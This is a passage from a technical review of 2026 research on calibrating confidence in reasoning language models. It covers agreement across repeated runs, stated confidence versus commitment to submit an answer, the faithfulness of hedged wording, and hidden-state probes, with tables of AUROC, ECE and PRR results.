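| XSTest (safe or unsafe prompts) | 0.202 → 0.155 | 0.122 → 0.089 | 0.135 → 0.064 |

ECE fell in every case, by about a quarter to three quarters, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of ordinary GRPO's. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best version of each trained model using test-set results.

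Part of the remaining error may come from the loss itself. Suppose that answers of a certain kind are right with probability q and that there are K options. The loss is then lowest when the model's confidence is

confidence = q + (1 − q) / K

With two options and q = 0.8, this is 0.9, so even a model that learned the target perfectly would be overconfident. These models reached 88% to 90% accuracy on OpenAI Moderation, and at that accuracy the excess would average five to six percentage points. The ECE left after training was seven to nine points.

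Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to output the correct label directly, gave a lower ECE than the new method in 9 of 12 comparisons. But those models answered without a reasoning trace, so implicit answer conditioning couldn't occur. The comparison therefore doesn't show that supervised training would calibrate an answer given after reasoning.

Yaldiz and colleagues also adjusted the probabilities after training with isotonic regression, which maps each probability to an estimated accuracy and keeps their order, though it can create ties. On OpenAI Moderation, this lowered ordinary GRPO's ECE to between 0.041 and 0.049, better than the new loss alone. Results on XSTest were less consistent, with an ECE of 0.128 for the smallest model and 0.016 for the largest. Combining the new loss with isotonic regression did better still for most models.

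The new loss also improved the ranking, which is a stronger argument for it because isotonic regression can do that only by merging values into ties. AUROC was higher than with ordinary GRPO in all six tests on the moderation datasets. For Qwen3-1.7B it rose from 0.567 to 0.779 on OpenAI Moderation and from 0.560 to 0.732 on XSTest, but for Qwen3-8B on OpenAI Moderation it rose only from 0.766 to 0.772. A model can therefore learn to put some information about likely errors into the answer token, even though after ordinary training that token mostly repeats the trace's conclusion.

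## March to September 2026: agreement across repeated runs

Yaldiz and colleagues had to train their models further before the answer token carried much information about errors. Running a model several times requires neither training nor access to token probabilities. Each run can follow a different trace, so the spread of final answers shows uncertainty that isn't visible in any single run. Three studies from 2026 measured how well agreement across runs ranks answers after reasoning. All three found agreement useful, but their results differ on whether reasoning makes it a better or worse signal.

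### What repeated runs measure and cost

In the earlier example, 60% of a model's traces end in A, 40% end in B, and every run gives a confidence of 0.999. Out of ten runs, about six would end in A, so agreement would be about 0.6.

Agreement is a rough measure when there are few runs. If a model answers A in 60% of runs and B in the other 40%, the share of A across ten runs has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15. With two runs, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, and it is 1 with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so more than half of such questions would appear certain. With eight runs, all eight match less than 2% of the time.

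Each extra run requires generating a whole trace. In Althoubi's data, Qwen3-8B with thinking on wrote about 7,100 tokens per question on average, so eight runs take about 57,000. On AIME problems, eight runs take about 128,000. But the runs don't depend on each other. Welch and colleagues point out that a server can therefore process them together, so the wait need not grow in proportion to the number of runs.

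### Agreement in vision-language models

Welch and colleagues measured agreement among ten sampled answers to each question. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column repeats the result for answer probability without reasoning, a measure that needs only one run.

| Dataset | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, prompted reasoning | Agreement, Thinking model | Answer probability, no reasoning |
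|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 | 0.710 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 | 0.525 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 | 0.450 |
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 | 0.432 |

On MathVista, prompted reasoning roughly doubled the PRR of agreement and roughly halved the PRR of answer probability. Across the four ordinary models, it raised the PRR of agreement in all 12 combinations of model and dataset that required knowledge or calculation, and lowered it in all four combinations that involved naming pet breeds.

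Agreement improved partly because it started low. Without reasoning, the answers were one to four tokens long, so agreement among ten of them is a coarse estimate of a probability that the researchers could read directly. If an answer has probability 0.98, all ten runs give it 82% of the time, so agreement usually doesn't distinguish it from an answer with probability 0.9999. The sampling settings for Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3 made this worse by discarding unlikely tokens, so that any token with a probability of at least 0.8 came up in every run.

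On the pet photographs and OK-VQA, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probability without reasoning ranked answers better than agreement did after reasoning, and it took a tiny fraction of the computation. Its direct answers were also slightly more accurate than the majority answers from prompted reasoning. On MathVista, reasoning was worth the extra computation for this model. The majority answer was right 73.6% of the time with prompted reasoning and 80.7% in the Thinking model, compared with 63.6% for a single direct answer. InternVL3 gained much less from reasoning on MathVista. Its direct answer probability had a PRR of 0.747, above the 0.699 for agreement after reasoning, and the majority vote was only about two percentage points more accurate than a direct answer.

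It is unclear why agreement got worse on pet breeds. The reasoning prompt had the models describe the visual cues they would use. Different runs may have described different cues and so reached different breeds, even for animals the model could identify without reasoning. That would add variation unrelated to whether the answer was right.

Prompted reasoning lowered agreement's expected calibration error (ECE) in all 16 combinations of ordinary model and dataset, even where PRR fell. For Qwen3-VL-8B on pet breeds, ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.103 while PRR halved. Agreement was still much too high on the hardest questions. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, Qwen3-VL-8B's majority answers were right 48% of the time after prompted reasoning, but an ECE of 0.336 implies average agreement of about 0.82 if the model was overconfident in every bin.

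### Adding a second run

Measuring agreement takes at least two runs, whereas a model can state its confidence in a single run. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared the two signals as the number of runs grew. They tested gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks. Three tasks were in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects such as health and economics, and six in the humanities and other subjects, including law and business. Most of the questions were multiple choice.

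The researchers collected ten runs per question, each with an answer and a stated confidence, and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them at random. For each set, they took the most common answer, breaking ties at random, and averaged the stated confidence of the runs that gave it. They also tried a combined score:

combined = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence

The table shows AUROC averaged over the models and the tasks in each group.

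| Tasks | Signal | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and related | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Science and related | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Science and related | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
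| Humanities and other | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities and other | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities and other | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In every group, the combined score from two runs did better than either signal alone from eight runs. Del and colleagues therefore recommend running the model twice and combining the signals.

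Adding stated confidence helps because agreement between two runs sorts questions into only two groups, those where the runs match and those where they differ. AUROC counts each tie within a group as half a point, and stated confidence breaks those ties. Suppose two runs match with an average stated confidence of 70%, while on another question two runs differ and the chosen run has a stated confidence of 95%. The combined scores are 0.85 and 0.725, so the matching pair ranks higher. A differing pair can rank above a matching pair only if its stated confidence is more than 50 percentage points higher. AUROC was nearly the same for most weightings of the two signals.

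The combined score also beat agreement at eight runs, where ties are less common, so stated confidence must contain information about errors that agreement lacks. The rank correlation between the two signals was lowest with few runs and in mathematics, where combining them also helped most.

Much of the large gain in mathematics that Del and colleagues emphasize comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the mathematics average. With eight runs, gpt-oss-20b's majority answer was right on 98.2% of them, which leaves about one error, so its AUROC depends on where that single error ranks. Without AIME, moving from one run's stated confidence to the combined score from two runs raises the mathematics average from 0.737 to 0.816. This reduces the gain from 0.129 to 0.079, much closer to the 0.064 in the other two groups. Mathematics still benefits more from further runs,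 and its average reaches 0.856 with eight.

The averages also leave out differences between tasks. Del and colleagues say that agreement doesn't overtake stated confidence within eight runs, but it did on four tasks. The differences were tiny in physics and engineering, but larger in law, where stated confidence reached only 0.594 with eight runs, against 0.668 for agreement, and on AIME, where it reached 0.817, against 0.900. The AIME comparison may be a little unfair to stated confidence, because the prompt used for the main results, which told models to reflect on their certainty, did worse in mathematics than a plain request for a number.

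Instead of sampling a second independent run, a user could have the model read its finished trace and judge the answer. Del and colleagues tried three prompts for this on a subset of the tasks. The best AUROC for any group was 0.764. None of the prompts improved much on asking for a confidence score in the original run, and a second independent run was a better use of the tokens.

All three models reasoned at length in the main tests, so those results don't show how reasoning changes agreement. Del and colleagues ran one relevant comparison, with gpt-oss-20b at low and high effort. With the same total number of tokens, agreement was markedly worse at ranking answers at high effort in mathematics, physics and psychology. High-effort traces are longer, so fewer of them fit within the same number of tokens, and this alone would make agreement coarser.

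### Wrong answers that coincide

Althoubi's September study makes the comparison with the number of runs fixed at eight per problem. It tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, along with four configurations from other model families. Each configuration was tested on 1,171 problems: 500 from MATH-500, 90 from AIME, 83 from the AMC mathematics contest, 198 from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro. For each Qwen3 model, the weights, prompt and sampling settings were the same with thinking on and off, and the share of runs with a usable answer differed by less than two percentage points on every benchmark.

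Agreement works best as a confidence signal when a model's wrong answers differ from run to run. Suppose three of eight runs reach the right answer. If the other five all give different answers, the right answer is the most common, with a low agreement of 0.375. If those five all give the same wrong answer, that answer is the most common, with an agreement of 0.625.

Althoubi measured this scatter with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random from the same problem are identical. If a problem has n wrong answers and nₐ of them are answer a, then

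C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, the three 12s contribute 3 × 2 = 6, the single answers contribute nothing, and the denominator is 5 × 4 = 20, so C = 0.3. C is 0 if all the wrong answers differ and 1 if they are all the same. The table gives the average C over problems with at least two wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on |
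|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with thinking on. If thinking had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since both models answered the same problems, and Althoubi puts more weight on the consistency across two models and five benchmarks than on this probability.

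Thinking also changes which problems enter the average. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with thinking off, but on only 25 with thinking on. Those 25 are presumably harder and may have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only problems where both settings produced at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few problems. In the other nine, the index rose again, by a median of 0.124. Only three of the nine 95% intervals in the paper's table exclude zero, so most of the individual rises are uncertain.

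Errors in the benchmarks could explain part of the effect. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly every time is recorded as repeating one wrong answer. This matters most on MATH-500, where the Qwen3 models with thinking on were right about 96% of the time and made few genuine errors. Matching the problems doesn't remove this possibility.

Althoubi also reports that Qwen3-8B gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with thinking on and 522 with it off. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as scattered. The collision index avoids this problem by comparing only wrong answers.

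The rise appears to come from letting the model think at all. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues (2025) in which forcing models to keep thinking after they would normally have stopped made their answers more varied and less accurate.

### How well agreement still ranks answers

Agreement was still a good signal despite these repeated errors. Althoubi reports its AUROC on MATH-500 and on the other four benchmarks pooled. Althoubi calls MATH-500 in domain because it was used to fit other signals.

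| Model | Benchmarks | AUROC, thinking off | AUROC, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other four | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-32B | Other four | 0.893 | 0.830 |

The larger drop on the pooled benchmarks may come partly from the pooling. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B got 19% of AIME answers and 76% of MMLU-Pro answers right, so a signal could score well just by separating the two benchmarks. With thinking on, the accuracies were 72% and 83%, so separating the benchmarks helps much less.

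The results vary by benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.723 for the 8B model and from 0.868 to 0.771 for the 32B model. On GPQA Diamond it hardly changed, going from 0.735 to 0.742 for the 8B model and from 0.772 to 0.773 for the 32B model. The settings with and without thinking are therefore about tied on GPQA, although Althoubi says the one without thinking does better.

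The argument there concerns a limit on AUROC in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model has accuracy a, the chance of guessing correctly is c, and the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. The share of questions it knows is then

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A perfect signal could rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could not recognize lucky guesses. Lucky guesses make up a share (1 − K)c / a of the right answers and earn only half a point each, so the highest possible AUROC is

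K / a + ½ × (1 − K)c / a

Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on GPQA was 38.6%, which gives K = 0.181. At that value, about 53% of its right answers would be lucky guesses and AUROC could not exceed 0.735, so its measured 0.605 is less poor than it looks. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA, thinking raised the limit from 0.838 to 0.902, but agreement's AUROC hardly improved.

### Voting with confidence weights

The most common answer across runs is more accurate on average than a single run's answer, but this benefit should shrink when runs repeat the same error. On MATH-500, voting across eight runs raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with thinking off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. Voting removed about 32% of the errors with thinking off and 31% with it on, although the gain in percentage points was much smaller with thinking on.

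Althoubi explains this by two effects that roughly cancel. Thinking makes wrong answers more alike, but it also leaves fewer problems on which most runs are wrong. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems with fewer than half the runs correct fell from 36.9% with thinking off to 13.6% with it on. When some but fewer than half of the 8B model's runs were right, the vote picked the right answer 13.0% of the time with thinking off and 6.7% with it on. This is consistent with repeated errors hurting voting, but there were too few such problems to be sure.

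Althoubi tested whether giving more trustworthy runs more weight improves the vote, using seven ways of weighting by confidence on all eight model settings and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority after correction for the number of tests.

The main reason is that weights seldom change the winner. If five runs answer A and three answer B, B wins only if the average weight of its runs is more than five thirds of the average for A's, which cannot happen when every weight is an answer probability near 1. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Even if the plain vote had been wrong in all of those cases, weighting would have raised overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. With so few differences, the tests had little power to detect a small benefit. Althoubi tested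 only weighting, so the results don't cover methods such as DeepConf that discard low-scoring traces before the vote.

Althoubi then used MATH-500 to fit a selector, a weighted sum of six signals that predicts which answers are right. The signals were agreement, trace length, a hedge count, answer-token entropy, answer log-probability and a probe. On the other four benchmarks, the selector ranked answers no better than agreement alone, with an average change in AUROC of −0.0003.

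Del and colleagues gained a lot by adding one signal to agreement, which seems to contradict this, but their study differed in three ways. They added a percentage stated by the model, which wasn't among Althoubi's six signals. They used fixed equal weights, so no weights learned on one benchmark had to carry over to another. And their gain was in ranking answers to different questions, which helps a user decide what to reject, whereas a weighted vote chooses between competing answers to the same question.

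### A reversed weight on answer log-probability

For Qwen3-8B, the selector's weight on answer log-probability was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi concludes that, with reasoning, a more confident answer token predicts a wrong answer. Implicit answer conditioning may explain this. The token's probability would show how firmly the trace had settled on its answer, and a firmly settled trace could be a bad sign among the errors that remain.

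The reversal did not appear in the larger model, Qwen3-32B, whose weight was negative both with thinking off (−0.080) and with it on (−0.379). Each weight comes from a single fit and is given without a margin of error.

A weight in a fitted combination also differs from the signal's own correlation with correctness. Take an ordinary linear regression with two standardized signals, and suppose that answer log-probability has a correlation of 0.3 with correctness, agreement has a correlation of 0.7, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The weight on log-probability is

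(0.3 − 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ −0.19

In this invented case, answers with higher log-probability are more often correct, but log-probability has a negative weight in the regression. The regression also includes agreement, and the negative weight corrects for the part of agreement that overlaps with log-probability but doesn't predict correctness. A change in the weight's sign could therefore come from a change in how the signals overlap.

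More direct evidence suggests that the answer token becomes uninformative more often than misleading. Althoubi scored a closely related signal, answer-token entropy, on its own, counting lower entropy as higher confidence, and found an AUROC between 0.586 and 0.618 on MATH-500 in all four Qwen3 settings. In the Thinking model that Welch and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between answer probability and correctness ranged from −0.05 to 0.31 across the four datasets.

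### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

Welch and colleagues found that reasoning usually improved agreement, while Althoubi found that it made agreement slightly worse. The most likely explanation is that "without reasoning" meant different things in the two studies. In Welch and colleagues' vision-language study, the models answered directly in a few tokens. In Althoubi's study, the Qwen3 models with thinking off still worked through the problems step by step, writing about 1,400 tokens per question on average and more than 3,000 on AIME.

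Althoubi's baseline is therefore closer to the prompted reasoning in the vision-language study, which averaged 168 tokens on MathVista for Qwen3-VL-8B. Both results could be true if some written reasoning makes agreement much more informative and a long exploratory trace then makes errors slightly more similar across runs. The drop that Del and colleagues saw in gpt-oss-20b between low and high effort fits this explanation, although they held total tokens constant rather than the number of runs.

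One exception is that agreement's PRR was slightly higher in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking than in the ordinary model with prompted reasoning on three of the four datasets, and clearly higher on MathVista. The two models have different weights, so training may have caused the difference. A direct test would run one model on the same questions with no written reasoning, a short trace and a long trace, using the same number of runs for each.

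### Errors that agreement misses

Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Althoubi cites *Too Consistent to Detect* by Tan and colleagues (2025), which drew 15 answers to each question and separated errors that appeared in every sample from the rest. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the answers varies, had an AUROC of 0.882 for errors that varied but 0.461 for those that never did. A wrong answer that always recurs has the lowest possible entropy, so it looks at least as certain as any right answer and more certain than many. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made such errors at least as often as smaller ones.

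Models can often repeat the same wrong answer on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested models without reasoning training and found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement across runs and correctness. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer to a GPQA question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because students submitted the runs and there is no record of the model versions. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from a preference for certain option positions. Changing the order of the options lowered the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%.

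Some of these errors recurred with different prompts and, in an exploratory check, in models from different companies. Asking a second company's model may therefore remove fewer errors than it would if the models made mistakes independently.

Voting can make such errors worse. If a model is right in 40% of its runs on a question and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority of nine runs is right about 27% of the time. Bahuguna found that, on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond problems, voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's chance of being right. Accuracy over the whole benchmark can still rise, because voting helps on problems where the right answer is the most common one. But none of three signals that take little compute, including agreement between runs, could identify the problems on which voting would hurt.

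Another kind of repetition may help choose between runs that disagree. Bahuguna describes an experiment by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut reasoning models' traces partway through and had the models write the rest again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the models returned to their original answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Among traces for the same problem, this signal had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80. It can only be used to choose among answers the model produces, so it doesn't help when every run is wrong.

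## June to September 2026: what the stated number tracks and whether training improves it

Del and colleagues' results show that stated confidence carries some information about correctness, but it may also reflect other things. A model might state 95% because it has strong evidence for its answer, or because it tends to stand by any answer it gives. The number is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to compare stated confidence with a second outcome besides correctness.

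### Right answers and submitted answers

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared a model's stated confidence with what it later did with its answer. The model first answered a question. It then received a separate prompt containing the question, its answer and its trace, and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A final prompt contained the same material and offered a choice between submitting the answer to a user and abstaining. The earlier prompts did not mention this choice. The final prompt also warned that some questions had no correct option and recommended caution.

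Four reasoning models took the test on four benchmarks. SimpleQA appeared as four-option multiple choice, and Humanity's Last Exam was open-ended. For each model and benchmark, Kumaran calculated how well stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones and how well it ranked submitted answers above withheld ones. The difference is

gap = AUROC (submitted or withheld) − AUROC (right or wrong)

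Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for correctness, then the gap.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-235B, thinking on | Kimi K2 Think | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.642, +0.041 | 0.535, +0.155 | 0.564, +0.126 | 0.673, +0.075 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and mathematics) | 0.682, +0.052 | 0.692, +0.183 | 0.579, +0.179 | 0.778, +0.186 |
| SuperGPQA (hard questions) | 0.633, +0.154 | 0.639, +0.266 | 0.588, +0.200 | 0.668, +0.171 |
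| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.618, +0.093 | 0.626, +0.160 | 0.619, −0.078 | 0.591, +0.245 |

The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. In the exception, Kimi K2 gave nearly every answer the same high confidence. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence predicted which answers it would submit with an AUROC of 0.96.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the number measures commitment, because a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness can also produce one. Suppose a model gives 50 answers 90% confidence and gets 45 right, gives another 50 answers 60% confidence and gets 30 right, and submits only the first 50. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence predicts submission with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because each confidence level includes both right and wrong answers.

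### What remained after removing other predictors

Kumaran tried to rule out this problem with four models that answered without reasoning. In these models, answer-token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, so it could serve as a proxy for the model's evidence. Kumaran used a linear regression to predict stated confidence from answer-token probability and kept the residual, the part the regression could not predict.

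Kumaran first removed from stated confidence whatever answer-token probability could predict. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, the remainder predicted submission with a median AUROC of 0.64 but predicted correctness only at chance, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran then did the reverse, removing from answer-token probability whatever stated confidence could predict. That remainder still predicted both outcomes, with medians of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for submission.

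Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and would predict neither outcome. That holds only if the noise affects the stated number and not the decision to submit. Suppose a model overestimates its knowledge of French painters. It will state higher confidence on questions about them and submit more of its answers, even though those answers are no better, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The test therefore shows that something unrelated to correctness influences both the number and the decision. This influence could be a disposition to commit or an error in the model's estimate of its own correctness.

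Experiments on internal activations also point to a shared influence. In Gemma 4 31B, run without reasoning, a probe read the hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. It predicted whether the model would submit the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Kumaran then found the direction in the activations that separated high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with answer-token probability. Shifting the activations along the remaining direction towards low confidence made the model abstain more often.

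The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because answer-token probability is a poor proxy for the model's evidence for its answer after a reasoning trace. Kumaran could calculate this probability for seven combinations of model and benchmark. After controlling for both answer-token probability and whether the answer was right, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its above-chance ability to predict submission. The two signals together explained little about correctness, but in six of the seven combinations, stated confidence alone accounted for more than half of what they did explain. So after a trace, the stated number does contain information about errors that answer-token probability lacks.

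### The same Qwen3 weights with and without a trace

The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took part both with and without reasoning, which gives a same-weights comparison.

| Measure | SimpleQA, no trace → trace | MMLU-Pro, no trace → trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% → 81% | 43% → 87% |
| Stated confidence, ECE | 0.268 → 0.139 | 0.311 → 0.052 |
| Stated confidence, AUROC for correctness | 0.557 → 0.535 | 0.645 → 0.692 |
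| Gap between submission and correctness | +0.10 → +0.16 | +0.05 → +0.18 |
| Answer-token probability, AUROC for correctness | 0.734 → 0.561 | 0.714 → 0.544 |

Reasoning lowered the ECE of the stated number on both benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the accuracy and ECE imply that average stated confidence rose from at most about 0.75 without a trace to at least 0.82 with one. Even so, calibration improved there because accuracy doubled. AUROC for correctness fell slightly on one benchmark and rose slightly on the other, but with about 500 questions in each test, neither change is clearly more than chance. Yoon and colleagues found much larger gains for smaller Qwen3 models on factual questions.

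Answer-token probability lost most of its usefulness as a confidence signal, as in earlier experiments. Kumaran tried to avoid saturation by measuring it when 95% of the reasoning trace was written, but on these two benchmarks the model's favoured option already had an average probability above 0.99 by then.

The two conditions differed in more than reasoning. Qwen3 always chose its most probable token when it answered without a trace, but it sampled its traces at a temperature of 0.8. The prompts also differed, and the model had access to its trace when it stated its confidence.

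### Why a report of commitment can predict correctness

Models submit right answers more often than wrong ones, so even a stated number that depended only on whether the model submitted its answer would correlate with correctness. In all 16 combinations, the reasoning models withheld a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, by 4.7 to 25.9 percentage points.

For a signal with only two values, AUROC depends on that difference:

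AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers submitted − share of wrong answers submitted)

On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b submitted 96.7% of its right answers and 70.8% of its wrong ones. The decision to submit therefore predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.78 for stated confidence. By the same calculation, stated confidence also predicts correctness better than the decision in all 15 other combinations.

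This doesn't settle what the number measures, because a model can be more or less committed to an answer, and a graded report of commitment would carry more information than a yes-or-no decision. Under either reading, the practical problem for users is that a high number predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

### Internal confidence and the wording of a trace

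A model also expresses confidence through its wording, as in "this must be 12" or "maybe it's 12". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the wording of each step in a trace matches the model's internal confidence at that step.

They estimated internal confidence in three ways:

- A recurrent score weights the token probabilities in a step by how the model's hidden states relate that step to the one before, then blends the result with the confidence carried over from earlier steps.
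- The second score uses DeepConf's token confidence, divided by 8 and capped at 1.
- The third comes from resampling. The model rewrites a step ten times from the same preceding text, and a judge counts how many versions are consistent with the original. Seven out of ten gives 0.7.

To measure decisiveness, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the wording of each step from 0 to 1, guided by examples based on how people interpret hedging phrases. Its scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings on short texts. If D is decisiveness and C is internal confidence, the match at one step is

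match = 1 − |D − C|

Gani and colleagues averaged this over the steps of each trace, then over traces, giving equal weight to each part of the confidence range the model uses. The table shows the averages for two reasoning models on five benchmarks. It also shows the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence across steps, which covers other models as well.

| Estimate of internal confidence | Match, DeepSeek-R1-8B | Match, QwQ-32B | Rank correlation across steps |
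|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent score | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.210 |
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.445 |
| Resampling | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.163 |

The correlations are weak to moderate, but they are better evidence than the match scores, which look stronger. Wording that never varies can also get a high match score. For example, if internal confidence is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and every step has a decisiveness of 0.75, the average match is 0.875. The match also depends on the somewhat arbitrary division by 8 in the token score, which doesn't affect the correlation except through the cap. When the researchers compared whole traces instead of steps, the correlation was 0.631 for token probabilities and only 0.104 for resampling.

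Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary assistants with versions fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen2.5-7B on SuperGPQA, fine-tuning lowered decisiveness from 0.959 to 0.584, while the recurrent estimate of internal confidence stayed near 0.92. The match between the two fell from 0.884 to 0.642. The model learned to hedge without becoming less certain internally, and they conclude that reasoning training made its wording less faithful.

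Less faithful wording can still be more accurate. Their comparison left out whether the answers were right. If the model often fails on these graduate-level questions, a decisiveness of 0.584 may describe its chance of being right better than 0.959 did. Internal confidence can also be far too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time, while the three estimates of its internal confidence averaged between 0.61 and 0.82, so wording that matched those estimates would have misled users by overstating its accuracy.

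Prompts that had made ordinary models' wording more faithful in earlier work had almost no effect on the reasoning models.

### A probe at the end of the trace

Hidden states can also be used to predict correctness directly. In September, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a hidden-state probe for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probe reads the activations h at the last token before the answer, when the trace is complete, and calculates

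p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on 10,000 TriviaQA training questions for which they knew whether the model's answer was right. They then tested the probe on new TriviaQA questions and on three other factual datasets. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
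|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. The probe was also better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For Qwen3-14B, its AUROC was 0.913 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence, and 0.826 on NQ-open, compared with 0.705.

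The ECE comparison on TriviaQA is not quite fair, because only the probe was trained on thousands of labelled questions. When Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA labels to recalibrate the stated numbers with isotonic regression, ECE dropped to 0.013, as good as the probe's. But on the other three datasets, the recalibrated numbers had an average ECE of 0.274, while the probe averaged 0.056. A stated 90% corresponded to much lower accuracy on harder questions than on TriviaQA, whereas the probe's score adjusted to the difficulty.

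The SimpleQA results need to be read with caution because accuracy was only 6.6%. A signal that gave every answer 0% confidence would have an ECE of 0.066, slightly better than the probe's. Discrimination was also modest. For Ministral, the probe's AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.531 for stated confidence.

### Training the model to state the probe's score

Users of a hosted model can't run a probe, because they have no access to its activations. Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe to prepare training data that would teach the model to state the probe's score itself:

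1. The reasoning model writes 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question, each with a stated confidence.
2. The probe scores every response.
3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end of the response and wherever the trace mentions a figure.
4. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, checks that the wording fits the new number, so that "definitely true" doesn't appear beside 35%.
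5. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the same model, from before its assistant and reasoning training, on 10,000 of the edited responses.

In one example, the model had to name the first British city to be a European City of Culture. It answered York with 85% confidence, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave 0.665, so the edited trace contains "around 66%" and ends with 66. The edit changes only the confidence, so the wrong answer stays in the training data.

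Fine-tuning minimizes the usual loss for predicting the next token, with extra weight on the final confidence for Qwen3:

loss = −Σₜ wₜ log p(tokenₜ | question and earlier tokens)

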